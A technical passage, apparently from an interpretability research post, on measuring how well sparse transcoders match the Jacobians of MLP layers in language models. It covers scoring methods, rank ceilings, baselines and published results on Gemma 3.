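Part of the disagreement between the two Jacobians follows from the architecture alone. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its input by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$. Differentiating $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$J(x)\,x = k\,f(x)$$

If the gates were exactly linear, doubling $x$ would double both $g$ and $u$ and multiply each neuron's activation by four. The MLP would be homogeneous of degree 2, and $J_{\text{MLP}}\,x$ would be twice its output. Real gates are only nearly linear. Multiplying the gradient of neuron $i$ by $x$ gives

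$$\nabla a_i \cdot x = a_i\left(1 + \frac{g_i\,\sigma'(g_i)}{\sigma(g_i)}\right)$$

and the factor in brackets depends only on the gate signal:

| Gate signal | Factor with SiLU | Factor with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.00 |

Neurons with negative gate signals can have quite different factors, but their activations are usually small. As long as neurons with open gates produce most of the output, $J_{\text{MLP}}\,x$ is about twice the output.

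In a transcoder without biases, each active feature has the value $e_f \cdot x$, so

$$J_{\text{TC}}\,x = \sum_f d_f\,(e_f \cdot x) = \text{TC}(x)$$

Without biases, a transcoder whose output is exactly right has half the correct derivative along $x$. Biases can fix this. For example, a feature with $e_f \cdot x = 2$ and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1, so it contributes $d_f$ to the output and $2d_f$ to $J_{\text{TC}}\,x$, which is the correct factor of two. But nothing in the training data favours this solution. Because of RMSNorm, no input is a longer or shorter copy of another, so the slope along $x$ is one of the derivatives that the data doesn't determine.

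Gemma 3 applies a second normalisation after the MLP. The MLP alone has a factor of about 2, but the MLP followed by the full normalisation has a factor of about 0, because the normalisation removes any change in length. A bias-free transcoder trained on the normalised output still has a factor of 1, so it disagrees with the target along $x$ under either convention.

This mismatch affects only one input direction out of 2,560, though the active neurons probably respond more to it than to an average direction. Removing the component along $x$ from both Jacobians and recomputing the score would show how much the mismatch matters. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a method that uses random vectors perpendicular to $x$ to estimate the size of a classifier's Jacobian with this direction removed.

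### Frozen gates

Another way to turn a gated MLP into a matrix is to treat the gate values as constants:

$$A(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma(g)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}$$

This is the second half of the true Jacobian, and $A(x)\,x$ equals the MLP's output exactly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extended the idea to entire models by also freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the resulting matrices reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, while the ordinary Jacobian gave a much larger error. However, each frozen matrix is accurate only at the input used to compute it, not at nearby inputs.

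More than one matrix can reproduce the output, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, froze only the nonlinear part of the gate function and halved the gradient through the product. This "half rule" also reproduces the exact output, but it divides the credit equally between the gate and the second signal. *RelP* (2025) uses the same rule to avoid what it calls "spurious doubling", as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

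The differences are easiest to see in a neuron that multiplies two inputs, $a = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the gate. At $(x_1, x_2) = (3, 2)$, its activation is 6.

| Method | Derivatives | Credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Predicted change if $x_1$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative | (2, 3) | 6 and 6 | 0.2 |
| Frozen gate | (0, 3) | 0 and 6 | 0 |
| Half rule | (1, 1.5) | 3 and 3 | 0.1 |

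The activation actually rises by 0.2. The true derivative gives each input a credit of 6, which is how much the activation falls when that input alone is set to zero. The two credits add up to 12, twice the activation. Setting both inputs to zero lowers the activation by only 6, which is the total the half rule gives.

A method that conserves the total is appealing for dividing an output among its inputs, and it can work well. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used the half rule to find circuits of about 200 neurons that accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour when tested in the original model. But we need the true derivative to learn whether a transcoder responds to changes in its input as the MLP does. Comparing the transcoder with $A(x)$ would remove the factor of two but count any dependence through the gates as an error. The half rule would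 distort the comparison less, because its matrix is close to half the true Jacobian when the gates are nearly linear, and halving a matrix doesn't change its cosine similarity with any other matrix.

### Keeping the cost down

For an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, each Jacobian takes up 26 megabytes in single precision. Storing the MLP's Jacobians for 8,000 tokens would take 210 gigabytes, so it makes sense to process a few tokens at a time and keep only the scores. Computing the MLP's full Jacobian for one token takes about 67 billion multiplications, about 850 times as many as running the MLP once. A modern GPU can do this for a few thousand tokens, but doing it at every training step is too slow.

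Much of this work is unnecessary. The cosine similarity requires the inner product of the two Jacobians (the sum of the products of matching entries) and the norm of each. Because the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of outer products, the inner product reduces to one number per active feature:

$$\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f^{\top}\,J_{\text{MLP}}\,e_f$$

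We can compute $J_{\text{MLP}}\,e_f$ without forming the full Jacobian. We multiply $e_f$ by $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, scale the two results by the neurons' derivatives, add them and multiply by $W_{\text{down}}$. For each feature, this takes about as much computation as running the MLP once. For 47 active features, it takes 3.7 billion multiplications in total, an eighteenth of the number needed for the full Jacobian. A skip transcoder needs an additional inner product with $W_{\text{skip}}$.

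The transcoder's norm, without a skip connection, depends only on dot products between its active features:

$$\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{f,\,f'} (d_f\cdot d_{f'})(e_f\cdot e_{f'})$$

The norm of the MLP's Jacobian also has an exact shortcut. Its square is a quadratic function of the vectors $\sigma'(g)\odot u$ and $\sigma(g)$, with coefficients that depend only on the weights. After we compute those coefficients once for a layer, computing the norm takes about 315 million multiplications per token.

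### Random probes

The squared distance between the Jacobians can also be estimated without working through the features one by one. Let $D = J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}$, and draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D v\rVert^2 = \lVert D\rVert_F^2$$

because the cross terms between different entries of $v$ average to zero. Each probe needs only the two vectors $J_{\text{MLP}}\,v$ and $J_{\text{TC}}\,v$, which Olah pointed out are cheap enough to use in a training loss. If the probes have length 1 instead, the average has to be multiplied by the number of inputs. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* also describes a version with random vectors on the output side, which uses the ordinary backward pass that training software already provides.

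The number of probes needed depends on the matrix. If the probes have normally distributed entries, and $D$ acts equally strongly on $r$ perpendicular directions and maps the rest to zero, a single probe has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/r}$ times the true value. That is 141% for one direction and 14% for a hundred. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) used random probes to keep the Jacobian of a small digit classifier small during training, and found almost no difference between one probe, three probes and the exact calculation. Training averages the errors over many steps. Averaging a distance over 8,000 tokens has the same benefit, but a score for one token needs many probes or the exact formula. Cosine similarity needs extra care because it divides by a norm, and noise in the denominator does not average out.

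*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids derivatives altogether. It adds small random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ to the input and uses

$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

This works for a smooth function such as the MLP but is risky for a JumpReLU or TopK transcoder. The chance that the noise pushes some feature across its threshold shrinks in proportion to $s$, but the resulting jump in the output stays the same size and its square is divided by $s^2$, so the contribution from jumps, averaged over many tokens, grows as the noise gets smaller.

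### Jacobians cheap enough for training

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) faced a larger version of this computational problem in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. To encourage each output feature to depend on only a few input features, they added a penalty to the training loss on the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of features. With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens per batch, that Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. Random probes wouldn't have helped, because they estimate the sum of squared entries and this penalty needs the entries themselves.

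They used TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on each side, so at most 32 × 32 entries per token could be nonzero. That is about a million times fewer. The block of active entries has the formula

$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W^{\text{enc}}_{\text{out}}\,W_2\big)\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\;\big(W_1\,W^{\text{dec}}_{\text{in}}\big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices of an MLP without gates, $h$ is the input to its neurons, and $\phi'$ is the derivative of their activation function. The outer matrices contain only the active features' encoder and decoder vectors. Computing the block takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need 32 backward passes. Training a pair of these autoencoders on a 70-million-parameter model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the Jacobian penalty added very little beyond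 the cost of training two autoencoders.

Farnik and colleagues' code did not handle gated MLPs, but they expected the extension to be fairly easy. It replaces $\text{diag}(\phi'(h))\,W_1$ with the two-term bracket in the gated formula. They studied the real MLP rather than a substitute for it, but their computation and the inner product with a transcoder's Jacobian both take little compute because one multiplies the weights by the few active vectors first.

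They also tested how well the derivatives predict larger changes. They lowered one input feature by 1 (a typical active value was 2.5) and recorded the change in one output feature. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly in 97.7% of pairs. Most of the failures came from output features that were near a jump and switched off when the input changed. The result is encouraging for first-order comparisons, but the MLPs had no gates and each test changed only one feature. A change to an attention head's output can shift the inputs of thousands of transcoder features at once, so there are many more chances for a feature to cross a jump.

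### Checking the code

A missing term or a transposed matrix still produces a plausible-looking score, so the formulas need a test against the functions themselves. Choose a token and a random direction $v$ of length 1, and compare $J(x)\,v$ with the central difference

$$\frac{f(x + hv) - f(x - hv)}{2h}$$

for a small step $h$. For the SiLU neuron with inputs (3, 2), the exact derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 2.1762, and the central difference with $h = 0.1$ is 2.1761. Code that left out the gate term would give 0, and code that used the sigmoid in place of $\sigma'$ would give 1.91. For the MLP, halving $h$ should cut the error to about a quarter until rounding error takes over. The test needs double precision. In the 16-bit format common for language models, numbers have only two or three significant digits, and a small step can disappear entirely.

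A transcoder is exactly linear as long as its active features stay the same, so its central difference should match $J_{\text{TC}}\,v$ up to rounding error. If the match is poor, it helps to compare the active features at $x + hv$ and $x - hv$ before looking for a bug. A single feature crossing its threshold between the two points adds $\theta\,d_f/2h$ to the difference, which can be much larger than the derivative when $h$ is small.

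## Choosing a score and reading it

For each token, the formulas give two matrices of the same shape, and a researcher has to summarise their differences in a few numbers. Only some scores depend on the overall size of the derivatives. A score can also weight all input changes equally or focus on those that matter for attribution. Any score needs a reference point, because sparsity limits how well even a faithful transcoder can score.

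### Alignment and distance

Lindsey and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski both report Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity of the two matrices treated as long vectors:

$$c = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\,J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}$$

The alignment equals 1 when the matrices are the same up to a positive factor, and it is negative when the transcoder tends to respond in the opposite direction from the MLP. In the two-input example, the inner product is 2 and the norms are 2 and 1.58, so the alignment is 0.63. Chance contributes almost nothing at the scale of a real model, because two 2,560 × 2,560 matrices with independent random entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.0004.

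Multiplying all of a transcoder's derivatives by ten leaves its alignment unchanged. The normalised Frobenius distance does depend on scale:

$$\frac{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F^2} = 1 - 2rc + r^2, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F}$$

A perfect match has a distance of 0, and a substitute with a constant output has a distance of 1 because its derivatives are all zero. A transcoder with an alignment of 0.3 and derivatives of the right overall size has a distance of 1.4, worse than the constant. Even with the best possible scale, $r = c$, its distance would be 0.91. For the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model, raising the slope from 1 to 10 leaves the output at the repeated point equally correct and the alignment unchanged, but increases the distance from 2 to 281.

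Scale matters in an attribution graph, so it makes sense to report $r$ next to the alignment. If a transcoder's derivatives were all twice as large as they should be, the paths through that MLP would look too strong relative to the paths that bypass it. The spread over tokens is also worth reporting, since an average of 0.5 could come from tokens that all score near 0.5 or from a mixture of very high and very low scores.

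### Weighting the input changes

The plain distance weights all 2,560 input directions equally. In *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input coordinate and compute the expected squared gap between two networks' outputs. For small $\sigma$, this equals the squared gap without noise plus $\sigma^2\lVert D\rVert_F^2$, where $D$ is the difference between the networks' Jacobians. (Their first-order expansion omits a curvature term, which vanishes where the two outputs agree.) The Frobenius distance therefore measures how differently the two networks respond to small noise that has no preferred direction.

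Attribution involves more specific changes, such as removing the output of one attention head. Suppose the changes of interest are vectors $\delta$ with second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]$. The expected squared disagreement, to first order, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D\delta\rVert^2 = \text{Tr}\big(D\,\Sigma\,D^{\top}\big)$$

and dividing by $\text{Tr}(J_{\text{MLP}}\,\Sigma\,J_{\text{MLP}}^{\top})$ gives a relative error. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, uses the same expression with a network's own Jacobian in place of $D$, and proves that it equals the expected squared change in the network's internal representation, up to terms that become negligible for small changes.

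The choice of $\Sigma$ can completely change the result. In the two-input example, at the input (2, 1):

| Input change | Layer's response | Substitute's response | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the only direction in the data | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| All directions equally | | | 0.625 |

The covariance of the layer's ordinary inputs is a poor choice for $\Sigma$, because for linear maps with centred inputs it makes the weighted distance equal to the reconstruction error. To test attributions to attention heads, one should draw $\delta$ from the outputs of single heads, converted to the scale of $x$. To test edges between features, one should draw it from the decoder vectors of upstream features. Neither method requires the full matrix $\Sigma$, since the sampled vectors can replace the random probes.

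A weighted score misses errors in directions that $\Sigma$ leaves out. Rajput proves a related result for training penalties in a linear model: if the penalty omits a direction that matters, the model stays sensitive to that direction however large the penalty is, and testing a finite set of directions can fail to detect this. The unweighted distance covers every direction, so it is useful alongside the weighted one.

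### Scoring a single feature

The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of outer products, one for each active feature, so each feature can have its own alignment with the MLP:

$$c_f = \frac{d_f^{\top}\,J_{\text{MLP}}\,e_f}{\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert e_f\rVert\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the MLP's output moves along the feature's decoder vector when the input moves along the feature's encoder vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski average this score over the tokens on which the feature is active. They also compute the alignment of a group of features by restricting the transcoder's sum to that group. The individual scores add up to the transcoder's overall alignment when each is weighted by $\lVert d_f\rVert\lVert e_f\rVert / \lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F$.

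A correct feature can have a low score because the MLP also does many other things. If a layer's Jacobian consists of 47 equally strong and mutually perpendicular parts, a feature that perfectly copies one of them scores $1/\sqrt{47}$, or about 0.15. These scores are therefore more useful for comparing features in one layer than for judging a feature in isolation. They also don't account for overlap, so two identical copies of a correct feature would each score as well as one copy, even if together they doubled the derivative.

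### The rank ceiling

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a transcoder with $k$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$, because the Jacobian is a sum of $k$ outer products, each of rank 1. The MLP's Jacobian can have a much higher rank, which limits how closely the two can align.

The limit follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of perpendicular outer products:

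$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1. The matrix maps each $v_i$ to $u_i$ scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The squared Frobenius norm of the matrix is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$.

Let $M$ be any matrix of rank $k$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the $k$ output directions that $M$ can reach. Then $M = PM$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

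$$\langle J_{\text{MLP}}, M\rangle = \langle P J_{\text{MLP}}, M\rangle \le \lVert P J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F\,\lVert M\rVert_F$$

A projection onto $k$ directions retains at most the $k$ largest squared singular values. Dividing by the two norms gives the rank ceiling:

$$\cos(J_{\text{MLP}}, M) \le \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

The first $k$ terms of the decomposition reach this limit exactly.

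The ceiling is lower when the singular values fall more slowly. With 47 active features and 2,560 singular values, it is 0.14 if the singular values are all equal, 0.73 if they fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{i}$, and 0.99 if they fall in proportion to $1/i$. An alignment of 0.3 would be impossible in the first case and poor in the third, so readers can't judge an alignment without knowing its ceiling. The ceiling also rises with the number of active features, so comparisons between transcoders should hold L0 fixed or show the ceiling for each. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the ceiling separately at every token, using the number of features active there.

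No real transcoder is likely to reach the ceiling, so comparing a transcoder with it tends to make the transcoder look worse than it is. The best low-rank matrix can use different directions on every token, whereas a transcoder is limited to a fixed list of features. A transcoder also has to match the MLP's output, which the ceiling does not require.

A skip connection removes the limit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed skip transcoders partly because each combination of active features gives only a low-rank linear map, while an MLP's local map has a relatively high rank. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can have full rank. For a skip transcoder, one can instead compute the smallest possible Frobenius distance, using the singular values of $J_{\text{MLP}} - W_{\text{skip}}$ after the first $k$. Scoring $W_{\text{skip}}$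 alone is also useful because it is the same on every token, so any alignment it provides doesn't show whether the active features have the right inputs.

### Small singular values from superposition

It may also be right for a transcoder to leave out part of the MLP's Jacobian. Superposition is a hypothesised scheme in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also represent other concepts. Olah argues that, under superposition, if one concept is active and ten neurons represent it together, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help represent. On this view, the nine small values are a by-product of sharing neurons, and a transcoder shouldn't reproduce them.

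A small calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose each of ten active ReLU neurons reads $e + r_i$ and writes $d + w_i$, where $e$ and $d$ belong to the shared concept and $r_i$ and $w_i$ to the neuron's other uses. Let all these vectors have length 1, with the input vectors perpendicular to one another and the output vectors likewise. The Jacobian is

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{10} (d + w_i)(e + r_i)^{\top}$$

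and its singular values are 11 and nine 1s. The shared parts add up, while the other parts point in different directions. A feature that reads exactly $e$ and writes exactly $d$ has an alignment of $10/\sqrt{130}$, or 0.88. The rank-one ceiling is 0.96. If Olah is right, the feature captures the concept perfectly and the missing 0.12 is not an error.

How far this argument justifies discounting a low score depends on how heavily the neurons are shared. If $r_i$ and $w_i$ each have ten times the squared length of $e$ and $d$, the singular values become 20 and nine 10s, and the same feature has an alignment of only 0.28. But the other nine singular values are no longer small, so they are harder to dismiss as a side effect.

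Researchers now disagree about whether MLP neurons share work in this way. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This result weakens Olah's premise but doesn't refute it, because a neuron could contribute one concept on each token and still respond if someone pushed its input toward another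 concept. A Jacobian includes that response.

The tail is also real, in that the MLP's output changes when the input moves in those directions. Leaving it out is justified only if those changes don't matter to the model's behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, apply a similar criterion to connections between interpretable components of a one-layer transformer. They call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and measure its effect on the model's outputs instead of assuming that small connections are unimportant. One could test a Jacobian's tail in the same way, by changing the MLP's input along the weaker singular directions and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

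### A wrong mechanism at the ceiling

A score can also be too high. In Olah's absolute-value layer, the Jacobian at the repeated point is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian is all ones. Their inner product is 3 and their norms are $\sqrt{3}$ and 3, so the alignment is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The identity has three singular values of 1, so the rank-one ceiling is also $1/\sqrt{3}$. The datapoint feature reaches this ceiling even though it makes every output depend on two irrelevant inputs.

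This happens because the identity's singular values are equal. Any feature that reads and writes the same direction has an alignment of 0.58 with it, including one that correctly copies the first coordinate and does nothing else:

| Solution | Alignment | Rank ceiling | Distance | Relative error when only $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datapoint feature, slope 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
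| Datapoint feature, slope 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| First coordinate only | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Three correct features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a slope of 1/3, the datapoint feature even ties with the correct single feature on distance, but the errors for separate inputs distinguish them. Choosing by reconstruction error would select the wrong feature, because the datapoint feature gets all three outputs right at the repeated point and the single feature gets only one.

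Dividing the alignment by the ceiling is misleading here because it would give the datapoint feature a perfect score. Merging three features into one lowers the ceiling along with the alignment. The raw alignment is more informative because it shows that three features could have reached 1. In the two-input example, the substitute scores 0.63, near its ceiling of 0.71, even though it does not depend on one of its inputs. So although a low ceiling can explain a low score, a score near the ceiling does not show that the transcoder depends on the right inputs.

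### Baselines

The MLP's own neurons provide a more realistic standard than the ceiling. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the neurons with the largest absolute activations at each token, as many as the transcoder has active features, and drop the rest from the MLP's Jacobian. Each neuron contributes one outer product, so the same rank ceiling applies. The baseline needs no training, and every remaining contribution is part of the real derivative. If a transcoder scores below this baseline, sparsity alone can't be the reason. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because a gated neuron's input gradient varies by token, whereas a transcoder feature has a fixed input direction. Giving each neuron a fixed input direction, such as the sum or difference of its two weight vectors, would remove this advantage.

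These neurons can have a good Jacobian score and still give a poor reconstruction. In Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons without any correction have an FVU above 1, probably partly because the normalisation after the MLP receives a different vector when most neurons are missing.

A second baseline keeps the active features and their decoder vectors but shuffles the encoder vectors among them. If the score hardly falls, the alignment comes from directions that the features have in common and not from pairing the right inputs with the right outputs. Averaged over all shuffles, the inner product with the MLP's Jacobian is

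$$\frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_f d_f\Big)^{\!\top} J_{\text{MLP}} \Big(\sum_f e_f\Big)$$

Shuffling lowers the average alignment of the three correct features in the absolute-value layer from 1 to 1/3. If a token has only one active feature, there is nothing to shuffle within that token, so one would have to use encoder vectors from elsewhere in the transcoder.

One can also train a transcoder while keeping its encoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for sparse autoencoders, training only the thresholds and decoder vectors. Two other baselines fixed the decoder vectors at random values or kept them close to those values. Such baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A high score on a metric that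 barely separates trained from partly random dictionaries is weak evidence that training found the right features. Jacobian alignment should therefore be compared against a partly random baseline too, and for transcoders the relevant one has a random encoder, because the encoder vectors determine which inputs get credit.

One can check whether the data determined the transcoder's derivatives at all by training a second transcoder that differs only in its initial weights, then comparing the two Jacobians with each other and with the MLP's. Suppose each transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of a common part and a seed-specific part, and the seed-specific parts are unrelated to everything else. If the alignment between the two transcoders is 0.2, the common part accounts for a fifth of the squared norm, and neither transcoder's alignment with the MLP can exceed $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45.

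Agreement between seeds is less informative than disagreement. Sparsity can favour the same wrong solution from any starting point, as it may with a datapoint feature, so two transcoders could agree closely and both be wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared individual features across seeds, matching them when both their encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This shows which features recur, while comparing Jacobians shows whether their combined input dependence recurs, which can happen even if the two transcoders split it among different features.

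### Larger changes

All these scores describe small changes to the input. Removing an attention head's output can be a large one, and its exact effect on the MLP depends on the derivatives along the whole path:

$$\text{MLP}(x+\delta) - \text{MLP}(x) = \int_0^1 J_{\text{MLP}}(x + t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

A transcoder that matches the MLP's Jacobian at $x$ could still diverge from it further along the path. For a JumpReLU or TopK transcoder, one also has to add the jumps that occur when features switch on or off. Shabalin and Piotrowski list as a limitation that their study covers only first-order faithfulness.

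Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows how much the size of a change can matter in a whole model. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers toward four different tasks when added at four different lengths. A single MLP is much simpler than a whole model, so this doesn't show that its response is equally irregular. But its response is easy to check directly by removing the head's output from the inputs to both the MLP and the transcoder, running each again, and comparing the changes in their outputs.

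### Equal derivatives and equal algorithms

Suppose a transcoder passed every such test. If two continuous functions have the same Jacobian at every input, they are the same function up to a constant. That is less than having the same algorithm. For example, the absolute value of a number has at least two formulas:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

The first is Olah's layer, and the second is a skip transcoder with one feature. When $x$ is negative, one of the layer's neurons is active but the transcoder's feature is inactive. The two still have the same derivative everywhere except at zero, where neither is differentiable. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example with two ReLU networks, one with one hidden layer and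 the other with two.

Olah replies that the gap is small for a single ReLU layer. The weights are an imperfect description of the mechanism because they include arbitrary choices. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer does. The Jacobian doesn't depend on these choices. It is the sum of the active neurons' outer products, and its variation across inputs shows which neurons are active together. Olah therefore considers the Jacobian, taken as a function of the input, to be in some sense a natural canonical form of the weights.

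Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove a precise result of this kind. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons and a single output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\text{ReLU}(A_i\cdot x)$$

The network's gradient changes only when the input crosses a boundary where a neuron switches on or off, and then by exactly $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$. The algorithm searches along a random line for these changes, each of which gives one neuron's $w_iA_i$ up to sign. It then determines the signs from the network's outputs at $2h$ more points. With high probability, this recovers the function using a number of queries that grows as $h \log h$ and does not depend on the input dimension.

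The proof requires the neurons' input vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Olah's absolute-value layer violates this condition because its two neurons for each coordinate have opposite input vectors and switch at the same boundary. A skip transcoder can therefore imitate the layer with half as many units. Without skip connections and biases, the two-neuron solution is unique apart from reordering and rescaling.

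MLPs in language models are further from these conditions. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer and only 2,560 inputs, so the neurons' input vectors can't be independent. Its neurons are gated, so the Jacobian changes gradually instead of jumping by one neuron's contribution at a time. Milli and colleagues also choose their inputs freely, whereas a comparison on text covers only the inputs that text produces. Even a ReLU network's function doesn't always determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that it does for a substantial set of weight settings in suitable architectures, but also describes four ways in which other weight settings can produce the same function.

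Olah's argument is also specific to one layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs deep networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, up to the usual symmetries, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights. Matching the Jacobian of a whole model would therefore reveal less about its mechanism than matching each MLP separately. For the same reason, the argument offers less support for cross-layer transcoders.

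## What Jacobian comparisons have found in language models

Most of the published measurements come from two studies. Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians on an 18-layer research model in 2025, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did the same on three sizes of Gemma 3 in 2026. Both found that another sparse substitute, with as many active units as the transcoder, matched the MLP's Jacobian more closely than the transcoder did. The two studies give different explanations for the transcoders' lower scores.

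### Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which each active unit multiplies the input by a low-rank matrix. They trained mixtures and transcoders of several sizes with matching parameter counts. At equal L0, the mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian alignment. The transcoders' alignment also appeared to fall as their dictionaries grew, while that of the mixtures was more stable.

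They attribute the difference to the low rank of transcoder Jacobians. In the mixtures they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, each transform had a rank between 32 and 512, so even ten active transforms could have a combined rank of 320 or more. This difference in rank probably does explain much of the result, but it also means that comparing at equal L0 favors the mixtures.

Rank can't explain why alignment fell as the dictionaries grew, because the limit on rank is the same for small and large dictionaries at a given L0. Elsewhere, the paper criticises transcoders for "shattering" computations into very specific pieces, such as a feature for the single sum 6 + 9. Larger dictionaries have room for more of these features, and a feature that detects a whole input and outputs a whole answer can have the wrong derivatives, as datapoint features do. The paper doesn't test whether such features caused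 the decline.

The paper describes its work as preliminary and many of its results as incomplete. It reports reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku but Jacobians only on the 18-layer model, so it's unknown whether the mixtures that reconstructed Haiku's MLP well also matched its Jacobian.

### Alignment in Gemma 3

Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the alignment layer by layer for six of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, a sparser and a denser one for each of the 4B, 12B and 27B models. In the later layers of all three models, the transcoders' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons.

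They give more detail for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where they also trained TopK transcoders of their own:

| Transcoder | Active features | FVU | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, sparser | 47 | 0.156 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope, denser | 154 | 0.106 | 0.296 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.276 |

The main text gives an alignment of about 0.3 at this layer. That fits the denser Gemma Scope transcoder but not the sparser one, even though the accompanying layer-by-layer plot is for the sparser one. The two figures may come from different samples of text.

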